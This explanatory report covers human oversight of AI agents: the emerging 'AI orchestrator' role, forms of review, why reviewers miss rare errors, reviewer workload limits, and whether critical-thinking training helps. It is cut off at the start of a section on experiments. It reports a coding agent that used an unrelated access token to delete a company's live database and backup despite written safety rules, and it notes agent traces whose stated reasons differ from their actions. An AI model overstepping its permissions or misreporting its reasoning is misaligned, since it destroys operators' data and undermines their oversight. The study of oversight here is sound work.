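# Human Oversight of AI Agents: The AI Orchestrator Role and Whether Critical-Thinking Training Improves Review

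## Overseeing AI agents and the job of AI orchestrator

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, browsing or sending messages, to reach a goal a person has set. Human oversight means directing, checking and, when necessary, stopping these systems. Their use at work is growing fast. According to Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), the number of active agents in the company's office software rose fifteenfold in the year to March 2026. Firms that use agents need people to approve plans, review results and challenge mistakes, and some now advertise this work as a separate job called "AI orchestrator". It remains uncertain whether reviewers catch agents' errors or simply approve the work, and whether training in critical thinking makes them better at reviewing it.

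### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot returns text, so a wrong price in its answer has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent runs the same kind of language model in a loop. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, the model generates a request to use one, and the program runs the tool and feeds back the result. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the loop reaches a limit. With an agent, a wrong price can lead to an order before anyone has read it, and every later step builds on that error.

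Take an agent in a purchasing department that needs 5,000 shipping cartons. The work might run like this:

1. The buyer states the task: get prices from at least four suppliers, put them in a spreadsheet, order from the cheapest one that can deliver within two weeks. Before that, somebody has chosen which mailbox, which websites and how much money the agent can use.
2. The agent drafts a plan, which the buyer can amend.
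3. The agent collects prices from supplier websites and sends e-mails to ask for quotes. The buyer can watch the messages go out, or require the agent to ask before it sends each one.
4. The agent fills the spreadsheet from the answers. The buyer can open it and compare the rows with the quotes.
5. The agent picks a supplier and prepares the order. Here the company can insist on an approval prompt, a request by the agent for permission to take one action.
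6. The agent sends the order and files a summary. The buyer can read the summary and try to cancel.

Suppose that at step four the agent records a pack of ten cartons as a pack of twenty. The supplier charges €9.50 a pack, so the spreadsheet shows 47.5 cents a carton instead of the true 95, and this supplier moves to the top of the ranking, ahead of a competitor who charges 62 cents. At step five, the buyer sees a prompt to approve 250 packs for €2,375. The order looks correct and even appears to save €725 on the next-best offer, but the company will receive 2,500 cartons, half of what it needs, at about one and a half times the competitor's price. The buyer will see the error only by opening the supplier's quote.

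Arrangements of this kind are used in practice. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) describes procurement agents that run a whole sourcing process against targets for cost, quality and risk, and pass exceptions and consequential decisions to a human for approval. The pattern is older and more established in software. Osmani's *The future of agentic coding* describes a typical job for GitHub's coding agent. A developer assigns it a task, and the agent sets up a temporary workspace, then writes and tests the code on a separate copy. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes, and waits for a person to review it.

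### Four forms of oversight work

Governance frameworks such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) points out that they assume oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like. The three researchers interviewed 17 software developers who use coding agents, most of them very experienced programmers, and sorted the answers into four forms of work: control set in advance, joint planning, monitoring during the run, and review afterwards. The study is small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. Because the interviewers asked explicitly about before, during and after the run, the researchers present the scheme as a useful way to organise the material, not as an exact description of practice. The scheme fits purchasing well enough.

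Control set in advance happens before the agent has a task. At this stage the person sees only a settings page and perhaps a file of standing instructions. They decide which tools and data the agent can use, which files it must never delete, and how much it can spend. Everything is still reversible because the agent has not acted yet, but the person has no behaviour to observe and has to guess which failures to guard against. In a larger firm, the person may not have access to the settings. One developer in the study used an agent that another team had configured and did not know who had chosen the model.

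Settings can also be either instructions or permissions, which are easy to confuse. An instruction, such as "do not order from new suppliers", is text given to the model, which may fail to follow it. A permission, such as an account that cannot pay new suppliers, applies whatever the model produces. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 that illustrates the difference. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which runs a software platform for car rental companies, had written explicit safety rules into his project's configuration as instructions. His coding agent encountered mismatched credentials while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, along with the company's live database and the backup. The token carried full permissions, including deletion,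 and the hosting provider's system had no confirmation step.

In joint planning, which Dhanorkar and colleagues call co-planning, the person reviews a draft plan and can remove a step, add a criterion, supply part of the solution, or split the task into pieces small enough to check one at a time. A mistake found at this stage takes only a few minutes to fix. It is hard to make the plan detailed enough, because people leave out what seems obvious to them and the agent fills the gaps, sometimes inconsistently within the same project. A good plan can also be carried out badly. The buyer who reads "compare suppliers by unit price" rightly approves it, but nothing in the plan hints at the pack-size error that comes later.

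During the run, the person can watch the trace, a growing record of the agent's steps, reasons and sources. They can pause the agent, correct it or end the run, but this affects only the steps it has not yet taken. It does not undo a sent e-mail, a payment or a file deletion. Crane was at his computer when his agent deleted the database, and the whole incident took nine seconds. The developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents work. The reasons in a trace also do not always match what the agent did, so a person who reads only the reasons can miss a bad action if the explanation sounds good.

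An approval prompt combines advance control with monitoring. A rule set beforehand stops the agent before a chosen action, and a person decides whether the action goes ahead. For the carton order, this is the last point at which the person can refuse with almost no loss.

The remaining form is review afterwards, which the developers talked about most. The reviewer gets the finished product, usually with the agent's own summary and sometimes with test results, and accepts it, repairs it, sends it back or discards it. How much they can still undo depends on how the company has built the workflow, and hardly at all on the reviewer's skill. Code on a separate copy hasn't affected anything else, so it can be rejected with nothing to undo, but the carton order has already been sent, so the reviewer can only request a cancellation. Review afterwards is also slower than it looks. The reviewer did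 not make the product and has to work out how it fits together before judging it. An agent that fixes one passage may also change others, so a careful reviewer has to reread everything after each correction.

### How review fails

Research on such checks uses several recurring terms for their failures, some older than AI agents. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when the agent used a code library she did not know, she would usually have to trust the model. The researchers count this as a sign of automation bias, though it stemmed from her lack of the knowledge needed to check the suggestion much more than from laziness.

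Automation bias leads to two types of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when a buyer orders from the supplier at the top of the agent's spreadsheet despite having a quote open that contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the agent normally marks expired quotes in yellow but misses one, a buyer who checks only yellow rows will order on a price that no longer exists. Advice to "question what the agent recommends" addresses commission errors but does not help buyers notice problems the agent failed to flag.

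Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many approval prompts. In the carton example, a cautious company might require the buyer's consent for every outgoing message. After approving thirty harmless requests for quotes, the buyer may approve the thirty-first message, which is the order, without checking it. More prompts give the buyer more chances to step in, but may make each chance less effective.

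The last term, rubber stamp, depends on two measures. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous items that a reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the reviewer rejects. A rubber stamp is a review step whose catch rate is close to zero, or no higher than its false alarm rate. The familiar case is the first, where a person approves everything. The second is harder to spot. For example, a buyer might receive 200 orders in a month, 20 of them wrong, and send back every tenth order unread to look diligent. On average, she would reject 2 of the 20 wrong orders and 18 of the 180 acceptable ones, or 10% of each group. Her manager could easily mistake the 20 rejections in her log for careful review.

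### What the orchestrator does

An AI orchestrator is a person whose job is to assign work to AI agents, check what they produce and decide what goes forward. Software that passes tasks between agents has nearly the same name. ServiceNow, a business software company, sells AI Agent Orchestrator, and Adobe has Agent Orchestrator. *The most important AI job of 2026* (Lee, 2026), written for ServiceNow, describes both the product and the human job and explains why the product does not make the job unnecessary.

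She lists eight duties for the orchestrator, including designing workflows for several agents, deciding whether a person or an agent should take a task, monitoring outputs and fixing errors, overseeing compliance and accuracy, handling the cases that agents pass to humans, and promoting the change within the company. Perhaps three of the eight are strictly review, so on her account review competes for time with a good deal of management and design. In IT Brew's *AI orchestrators are the newest in-demand AI role*, Armando Franco of TEKsystems Global Services, an IT services firm, makes review more central to the job. He places the orchestrator at the hand-off between agents, where one agent gathers data and chooses an action, and the orchestrator reviews that decision before the next agent receives it.

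Advertisements give a more concrete but more mixed picture. circuscompany's *AI Orchestrator (AI Product Builder)* (2026) offers a one-year freelance contract with a Korean maker of educational apps. (The job board has not confirmed that the poster belongs to the company.) The successful applicant will lead a team of agents through planning, design, development and marketing, check their work and take responsibility for the results. Applicants should present an AI project of their own and explain how they directed the tools and checked the output. The duties include reviewing the agents' code and taking responsibility for its quality, yet the advertisement lists the ability to read code only as "nice to have". Someone hired without that ability would be in the same position as the developer with the unfamiliar library, except that the company would expect them to judge the code.

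The same title can also refer to a different occupation. Virtual Vocations' *AI Orchestrator* (2026) is an advertisement for an engineer with at least three years' experience and expertise in Python to design and maintain the software layer through which agents exchange tasks. The job summary does not mention reviewing the agents' output. Review work can also appear under a different title. An advertisement on Jobverse includes quality checks on AI agents' output among the duties of a technical team leader with at least eight years' experience. In *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers*, Srinivasan and Wei (2026) prefer the name "agent manager" for people responsible for how agents perform and work safely alongside humans. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, holds that orchestration is a change in existing roles, not a new job title.

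The employers agree that the job requires knowledge of both business and technology, but they differ on the proportions. Franco wants someone who knows the business "in and out" and understands the technology well enough to notice that an agent has gone into a particular database. Lee wants someone who can break a process into steps and has enough technical literacy to ask the right questions, but doesn't require an engineering degree. Kevin Gosschalk, who heads the security company Arkose Labs, told IT Brew that he looks for people with a passion for new technology, though that passion is little indication of whether they will find mistakes.

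The accounts are vaguest about authority. circuscompany lets its orchestrator decide whether a product is ready for release. Sogeti Labs, part of a consulting firm, lets the "agent manager" widen an agent's scope or restrict its autonomy. Elsewhere the power to stop work is at best implied. Microsoft's list of questions that advanced firms still need to answer includes who reviews agents' performance and who has the authority to change the workflows they run. James Cook, a senior partner at IBM, gave Aquino an example of how easily responsibility becomes unclear. An employee asks a personnel agent about parental leave, and the agent explains the policy, calculates eligibility, suggests a plan and files the request. If one of those steps is wrong, personnel, IT, compliance or the owner of the process might be responsible. A reviewer who spots the error needs to know which of them can halt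 the agent.

### How common the job is, and whether it will last

The figure most favourable to the new title comes from Lightcast, a labour-market data company. IT Brew reports that Lightcast counted 739 listings for AI orchestrators in February 2026, up 1,294% in a year, which implies about 53 listings in February 2025. Growth from such a small base shows little more than that employers have begun to use the phrase.

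Lightcast's own analysts are less enthusiastic. In *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, Hatton and Lowney found over 86,000 postings in 2025 that mention skills related to AI agents, but they call titles such as "AI orchestrator" the exception. Even if every month of 2025 had matched the 739 listings of February 2026, the title would have accounted for some 8,900 postings, about a tenth of the total, and the real share must have been far smaller. Most of the 86,000 postings are for engineers who build agents, and given advertisements like the one on Virtual Vocations, some of the 739 probably are too.

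Data from later in 2026 point to growth in the work, but not necessarily in the use of the title. *Human-AI collaboration hiring accelerates as industries redesign work* (Gibson, 2026) reports an analysis by the research firm GlobalData, which found that job postings mentioning work between humans and AI kept growing in the second quarter. That category is far wider than AI orchestrator jobs. In July, the freelance marketplace Upwork (2026) announced the "early emergence" of the AI orchestrator and reported that earnings of freelancers who do more complex work with AI had risen 45% in a year. The higher earnings show that clients value these freelancers, but not that they find more errors.

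Upwork's staff have described the role in two different ways. In March its chief executive, Hayden Brown, spoke of intense demand for AI orchestrators in an interview with Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*. In August the head of its research institute, Jennifer Brett, told Dunham (2026), in *Stop hiring AI operators. Start hiring AI orchestrators instead*, that the phrase was her team's working label for a set of skills and that candidates would not find it as a title in a job listing. Brett's statement is too strong if taken literally, since a few hundred listings had used the phrase in February, but it describes the market more accurately than the talk of a boom does.

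Franco expects the job to be permanent. He argues that agents resemble junior employees and that somebody will always have to check changes before they go live. Sogeti Labs reaches the same conclusion because companies are deploying dozens of agents, and autonomy is growing faster than the capacity to oversee it. Gosschalk agrees that companies need people to manage agents now, but would not be shocked if another AI system were doing the orchestrator's work in about 18 months. Hatton and Lowney leave open whether titles for this work will become common, as "social media manager" did, or whether the skill will become part of ordinary jobs, as using e-mail did.

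ServiceNow, Microsoft and IBM sell agent software, and buyers who trust human oversight are more likely to buy it. TEKsystems sells IT services and staff, Sogeti sells consulting, Upwork makes money from freelancers, and Ferrazzi and Smith work for a firm that coaches executives on how people and AI should collaborate. These interests don't refute their claims, but their agreement that companies need orchestrators counts for less than it would from disinterested observers. Gosschalk's company hires for such roles, and he has no obvious reason to downplay them.

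The two forecasts may also concern different parts of the job. Gosschalk is talking about managing agents, which software could well take over. Lee argues that a human is needed because AI cannot take responsibility for bad outcomes, and better software does not change that. If both are right, orchestrators in a few years will see less of what the agents do but still be responsible for all of it, which makes them likely to approve work without properly reviewing it.

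### The skill the job is supposed to need

People who write about this job usually say it demands judgment or critical thinking. Microsoft asked 20,000 AI-using workers in ten countries which human skills become more important as AI takes on more work. Quality control of AI output came first, with 50%, and critical thinking, which Microsoft defines as analysing information objectively and making a reasoned judgment, came second, with 46%. Aquino uses the heading "Agentic AI needs critical thinkers", and Redshift Recruiting's *How to Hire AI Operators* advises employers that judgment matters far more than speed or technical depth when outputs conflict or look doubtful. These are opinions about what the job requires, and the survey did not ask respondents to find any errors.

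The second part of the claim is that companies can teach the skill. Aquino promises that readers can learn "the new critical thinking skills" to keep their agents in check. Ferrazzi and Smith complain that companies train employees to write better prompts but not to direct and question agents. Built In's *This Is the Next Vital Job Skill in the AI Economy* describes employers who already run programmes in managing agents, and recommends such training as a business opportunity for companies that sell agents.

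Franco's requirement that the orchestrator know the business thoroughly suggests that good review may depend on experience more than on critical thinking. In the carton example, a buyer with a questioning habit might open the supplier's quote on principle, while a buyer who has ordered cartons for ten years would open it because 47.5 cents is too low a price. If the experienced buyer catches most of the same errors, and does so faster, a course in critical thinking is the wrong thing to buy. A test of such training should therefore check whether reviewers who think more critically reject more of the agents' mistakes without rejecting more of the sound work, and whether a course can teach ordinary employees to do this on material it did not cover.

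## What determines how many errors a reviewer catches

The easiest figure to collect about a reviewer is her approval rate, the share of items she lets through, because the software logs every click. A reviewer who approves 97% of an agent's prompts may be doing so without checking them, but a reviewer who stops every dangerous action can have the same approval rate.

### What the approval rate leaves open

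Three quantities determine the approval rate. Prevalence, p, is the share of reviewed items that are wrong or dangerous. The others are the catch rate, h (psychologists call it the hit rate), and the false alarm rate, f. A reviewer approves an acceptable item unless she raises a false alarm, and she approves a bad item whenever she misses it. So:

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − h)

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 approval prompts and 1% of them are dangerous. The reviewer has a catch rate of 15% and a false alarm rate of 2.9%. On average, she approves 961.3 of the 990 acceptable prompts and 8.5 of the 10 dangerous ones, or about 97% of all prompts. The table compares her with three other reviewers of the same prompts.

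| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts rejected (of 10) | Acceptable prompts rejected (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Catch rate 15%, false alarm rate 2.9% | 1.5 | 28.7 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 0.3 | 29.7 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The perfect reviewer approves more items than the poor one, and the poor one looks the same as a reviewer who decides at random. When 1% of items contain errors, a 97% approval rate is compatible with any catch rate. A reviewer with that approval rate could miss every error and wrongly reject 3.03% of the correct items, or catch every error and wrongly reject 2.02% of them, and nobody could tell which from the log.

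A very high approval rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate if the prevalence of errors is known. A reviewer who approves 99.9% of prompts when 1% are dangerous has rejected at most a tenth of the dangerous ones. But companies seldom know the prevalence, since measuring it would require someone to check the items properly.

Changes in the rate over time are just as ambiguous. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking whether a reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less often. A decline could mean that she has started to acquiesce, that the agent has improved, or that she has learned to stop raising false alarms. They also suggest watching for reviews that take less time while the approval rate stays the same, which is a better clue, although people also get faster with practice. They acknowledge that both measures are a form of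 workplace surveillance. Reviewers who know about the measures can also adjust their behaviour to look good.

To estimate a reviewer's catch rate, a company needs items whose true status it knows. It can plant known errors, called seeded errors, among the real items and count how many she rejects. A small number of seeded errors gives an imprecise estimate. If she rejects 3 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. If she rejects 15 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 9% to 24%. But adding 100 seeded errors to the 1,000 prompts raises the share of errors from 1% to 10%, and people find errors more easily when errors are more common, so the test may overstate her usual catch rate. The seeded errors also need to be as hard to spot as the real ones.

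The alternative is to wait and see which approved items later turn out to be wrong, but this takes longer and reveals only the errors that somebody eventually notices. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on human review of AI-written material, explains why the errors a company has already caught are a poor guide to the ones it missed. If reviewers check V items, a share p of the items are wrong, and reviewers catch a share h of those errors, then they catch V × p × h errors and miss V × p × (1 − h). The institution sees and responds to only the caught ones. Suppose a company's agents place 1,000 orders a month, 10 of them wrong, and the buyer catches half of the errors. A year later the agents are better and place 2,000 orders a month, 12 of them wrong, but the busier buyer catches only a quarter. The number of errors in her log has fallen from 5 to 3, which looks like progress,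 but the number she missed has risen from 5 to 9.

### Skill and readiness to reject

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at telling bad items from good ones, or simply by rejecting more items. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes. It assumes that each item arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Bad items arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some good items look suspicious and some bad ones look fine. The reviewer rejects every item that arouses more suspicion than her threshold.

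The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). It describes how well she can tell the groups apart, whatever threshold she uses. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, then

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. For the reviewer who catches 15% with 2.9% false alarms, z(h) is −1.04 and z(f) is −1.90, so d′ is 0.86. Someone who rejects at random has a d′ of zero.

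Suppose her manager tells her to be stricter, and she lowers her threshold until she catches half of the dangerous prompts. Her d′ hasn't changed, so her false alarm rate rises to 19.5%, and she rejects 193 of the 990 acceptable prompts instead of 29. To catch 80% of the dangerous prompts, she would have to reject almost half of the acceptable ones. A colleague with a d′ of 2 could catch 54% with a false alarm rate of 2.9%.

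A training course or review procedure improves review only if it raises the catch rate by more than it raises the false alarm rate. A course that only makes people reject more at random fails this test. If a reviewer rejects, without looking, one in ten of the prompts she would previously have approved, her catch rate rises from 15% to 23.5%, a gain of 8.5 percentage points, but her false alarm rate rises from 2.9% to 12.6%, a gain of 9.7 points. In general, if her original catch rate is h and her original false alarm rate is f, randomly rejecting a share r of what she used to approve raises the catch rate by r(1 − h) and the false alarm rate by r(1 − f). The false alarm rate rises more whenever she was better than chance to begin with (h > f).

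This test is only a minimum, because the reviewer who became stricter also passes it. Her catch rate rose by 35 points and her false alarm rate by less than 17. To show that a course improved a reviewer's judgment, researchers must find a higher d′, or a higher catch rate at the same false alarm rate. They can't establish either from the number of planted errors found alone.

Being stricter may still be worth it. In the example, it stops 3.5 more dangerous actions but causes about 164 more needless rejections, or about 47 for each dangerous action stopped. The ratio is high because errors are rare, so even a small rise in the false alarm rate affects many correct actions. Those extra rejections are worth accepting if the dangerous action would have deleted a company's database, but not if it would have misspelled a supplier's name.

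The information a reviewer sees limits d′ regardless of effort or attitude. In the carton order described earlier, the error is visible in the supplier's quote but not in the approval prompt. A buyer who doesn't know carton prices can't tell this order from a correct one, however carefully she reads the prompt. If she opens the quote for one order in five and notices every pack-size error in those quotes, she catches about 20% of all such errors. She would catch more by opening more quotes than by thinking harder about the prompt.

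### Reliable systems and rare errors

Once reviewers have the evidence in view, catching errors depends on their attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether an automated system's steady reliability weakens that attention. Volunteers at a simulated cockpit did two tasks by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did well in either case. An orchestrator's position closely resembles that of the volunteers who missed most of the failures, since review is only one of several duties and the agent may work at much the same standard for weeks.

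A reliable agent also makes errors rare, and people tend to miss rare targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and his co-workers proposed that after each correct "nothing here", people tend to give up a little sooner the next time, until they stop searching before they have had time to find the target.

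In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment but let 10 of their 20 participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Each participant looked for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit in 1,400 displays. Those without the key missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays had one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did. Those with the key missed only 4%, 10% and 10% after corrections, and nearly all of their corrections were of misses. They had evidently seen many of the tools but pressed "absent" out of habit before they could stop themselves.

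Without the key, the false alarm rates in this experiment fell along with the catch rate, from 0.70% to 0.22% to 0.06%. Putting the average rates into the formula for d′ gives about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, so the participants could still tell tools from toys equally well but had become much less ready to report a tool. The false alarm rates rest on a handful of responses, so the close match between the three values is partly luck. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that both rates generally fall in this way. It adds that people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, and they can't correct an error they never looked at.

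The correction key does not always solve the problem. In later experiments, people still missed more targets when targets were rare, even when they had to slow down and could change their answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forced slowing and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on the answers, which also increased false alarms.

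People with practice in the job also miss rare targets. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found this in trained screeners, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists the same effect for road hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. The rarity of a particular kind of error may matter as well as the rarity of errors overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A buyer whose agent often leaves out delivery dates may quickly notice a missing date but overlook a pack-size error that occurs once a year.

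Applying this finding to AI agents requires caution. Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment spent under three seconds on each display, whereas radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and a large radiology study that Fleck and Mitroff cite found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. The finding probably applies best to short approval prompts that a reviewer clicks through in seconds, and less well to an agent's report that takes an afternoon to read. Finding a faulty order also differs from spotting a hammer in a picture, because the reviewer has to compare, calculate and remember, which none of these experiments measured.

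When errors are rare, reviewers may also flag too much. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts missing rare targets with widening the definition of a target as clear cases disappear. A buyer reviewing orders with few serious errors might start sending them back over trivial details. Earlier research suggests that feedback determines whether reviewers miss errors or flag too much, and in most review jobs, reviewers learn about missed errors late or never.

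In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. This decline could help explain why reviewers get worse over a long session, but the rare-target results do not depend on it. Fleck and Mitroff gave half of their participants the rare targets first and the other half the frequent ones first, and the order made no systematic difference.

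The clock task also differs from most review in how long the signal lasts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments vanish, while a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. The vigilance research therefore applies mainly to watching an agent's live trace, where the important line can scroll past in a second. An approval prompt stays open until it is answered, so a tired reviewer can at least take a break before answering.

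### How many agents one person can check

Even a rested reviewer with all the evidence needs time to read it. Naito writes this as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time needed to review one item properly, and C the reviewer time available. A buyer with 60 orders a day that need ten minutes each needs ten hours. If she has only five hours, she can review half of the orders properly or spend five minutes on each, and her catch rate falls either way.

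Naito presents the inequality as an untested hypothesis about institutions, but he cites evidence from patent offices that time per item affects quality. When examiners are promoted and get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. These examiners are experienced, so a lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

A similar calculation gives the number of agents one person can supervise:

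number of agents = (time an agent can run alone ÷ time a check takes) + 1

Researchers who study people who operate several robots at once call this number "fan-out". Suppose each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs a five-minute check. While one agent works, the reviewer can check four others, so she can keep five agents busy. If each check takes 20 minutes, she can manage only two.

Both figures are upper limits, because they assume that the agents finish at evenly spaced times, that she switches between tasks without effort, and that she does nothing else all day. If she needs three minutes to recall what an agent was doing before she begins a five-minute check, the limit drops from five agents to three. An orchestrator who also has to design workflows and deal with colleagues could supervise even fewer.

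If someone else assigns her ten agents with 20-minute runs, then by the same formula she has to finish each check in about 2.2 minutes to keep them all busy. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can either let the agents wait, which defeats the purpose of having ten, or approve work she hasn't finished reading. A manager who counts completed tasks will notice the waiting much sooner than the hasty approvals.

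Longer agent runs let one person supervise more agents only if checking time grows more slowly than run time, as when an automated test can verify most of the work. With 60-minute runs and five-minute checks, one person could supervise 13 agents. But an agent that works three times as long usually produces more to check, and if the check also takes three times as long, the limit remains five.

Naito also proves that if the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load will eventually exceed capacity, however much spare capacity there is at the start. If the load grows 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays level, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. His analysis concerns places such as patent offices, where anyone can submit as much as they like. A company can avoid the overload by running fewer agents,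 though this is harder when agents set off other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists oversight that becomes overloaded faster than humans can intervene among the failures of such systems.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

A company can catch more errors by adding a second reviewer. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, the second catches 60% of the 40% the first missed, so together they catch 84%. The combined catch rate is 1 − (1 − h)², where h is each reviewer's catch rate. For two reviewers who catch 15% each, it is about 28%. If either reviewer can reject an item, the false alarm rate rises in the same way, from 2.9% to 5.7%.

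Calculations that treat two reviewers' misses as unrelated overestimate how many errors they catch together when both miss the same things. In a hypothetical batch of 100 wrong carton orders, 40 errors are visible in the prompt and 60 only in the supplier's quote. Each reviewer reads only the prompts and spots three quarters of the visible errors, so each catches 30. If their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 51. They actually catch 37 or 38, because neither sees the other 60 errors. Adding more reviewers who read only the prompts could never raise the total above 40. A second reviewer who opened the quotes would do far better, even if she were less careful.

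Reviewers can also influence each other. Someone who sees that a colleague has already approved an order has less reason to open the quote, and the colleague may have been less careful because she knew another check would follow. In the experiments by Wolfe's group, two people searching together did not find more of the rare targets. A second review is most useful when the second person works from different evidence and doesn't know what the first decided.

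### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

How many errors a reviewer catches depends on her knowledge as well as her attention and time. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation reduces operators' knowledge. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to monitor a system that usually works and to intervene when it fails in unfamiliar ways. Intervening takes skill and a good grasp of the current situation, and she loses both when she no longer does the work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

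Mitchell and her co-authors apply this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say an agent's user is overloaded because she has to pursue her own goal, follow a long, fast-moving trace, and judge each requested action as an expert would. She copes by taking shortcuts, and because the agent does the work, she gradually loses the skill and awareness she needs to judge it. Developers may then treat her hasty approvals as a sign of success and use them to train later systems, which would produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that invite even hastier approval.

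The evidence for overload and shortcuts comes from people who use agents. Most of it is from interviews conducted by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A workshop paper on programmers' engagement with coding agents supports the same conclusion. Two of the more vivid descriptions of the tedium of the work come from a blog post and an anonymous Reddit comment. These sources make it plausible that reviewers take shortcuts, but they do not show how many errors reviewers miss as a result.

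The argument that overseers lose skill relies mostly on analogy to doctors who use image-recognition software, students who use chatbots and people who write essays with a language model. The research on lost awareness is older and covers automation in general, as well as operators of unmanned vehicles, who resemble people overseeing agents in that they supervise several machines at once. None of these studies tested the same people's ability to catch agents' errors before and after months of overseeing agents, which is the evidence needed to support the slogan. The feedback into training is a hypothesis, which the paper calls a "potential" loop. It is supported by findings that people prefer chatbots that flatter them, but preferring a flattering answer is quite different from approving a dangerous action.

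The slogan also conflates two processes with different remedies. Tiredness and boredom come from the overseeing itself. They make a reviewer quicker to approve, and a break or a change of task should largely reverse them. Loss of skill comes from no longer doing the underlying work. It lowers d′, so it would affect even a well-rested reviewer, and the remedy would be to do some of the work without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both remedies. A company could find out which it needs by comparing catch rates on seeded errors at the start and end of a shift, and again over several months. A buyer who reviews an agent's orders in the morning and places her own in the afternoon might still get tired, but she would probably remember carton prices.

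One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues consider is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions within a plan that is already under way. This difference is real and could make adapting harder. Their second reply, that reports of mental decline are multiplying, is weaker because it relies on personal accounts and on brain recordings of people writing essays. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt in time, and cite research in which training models to reason better made them invent more information about their tools.

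Another objection to critical-thinking training is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Advocates of training accept part of this, and several of their own proposals improve the interface, such as grouping related actions into one review. But a reviewer still has to read an explanation critically, since it can be wrong or make her trust the agent too much. A better screen also doesn't help someone who has been approving actions for six hours or who doesn't understand the task. In the carton example, displaying the supplier's quote next to the order would make the error visible, but the buyer would still have to look at it.

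The remaining objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that they need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. A milder version, which is harder to dismiss, is that better agents may make reviewers worse at catching errors and still leave fewer errors overall. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as targets became rarer, but the number of missed targets per 1,000 images fell from 35 to 3. An organisation that cares about the total number of undetected errors should welcome that change.

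Naito answers that the total number of errors also depends on how many tasks the agents do. If a company responds to a tenfold drop in the error rate by giving its agents twenty times as many tasks, the number of errors doubles, and the reviewer has become less likely to notice them.

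## Experiments in which people check the work of AI agents

Research on baggage screening and cockpit monitoring suggests that people who review AI agents will miss many errors. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by giving people an agent's work with known errors in it and counting how many errors they catch. So far they have done this with approval prompts, plans, finished answers and finished code.

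### One dangerous command per session

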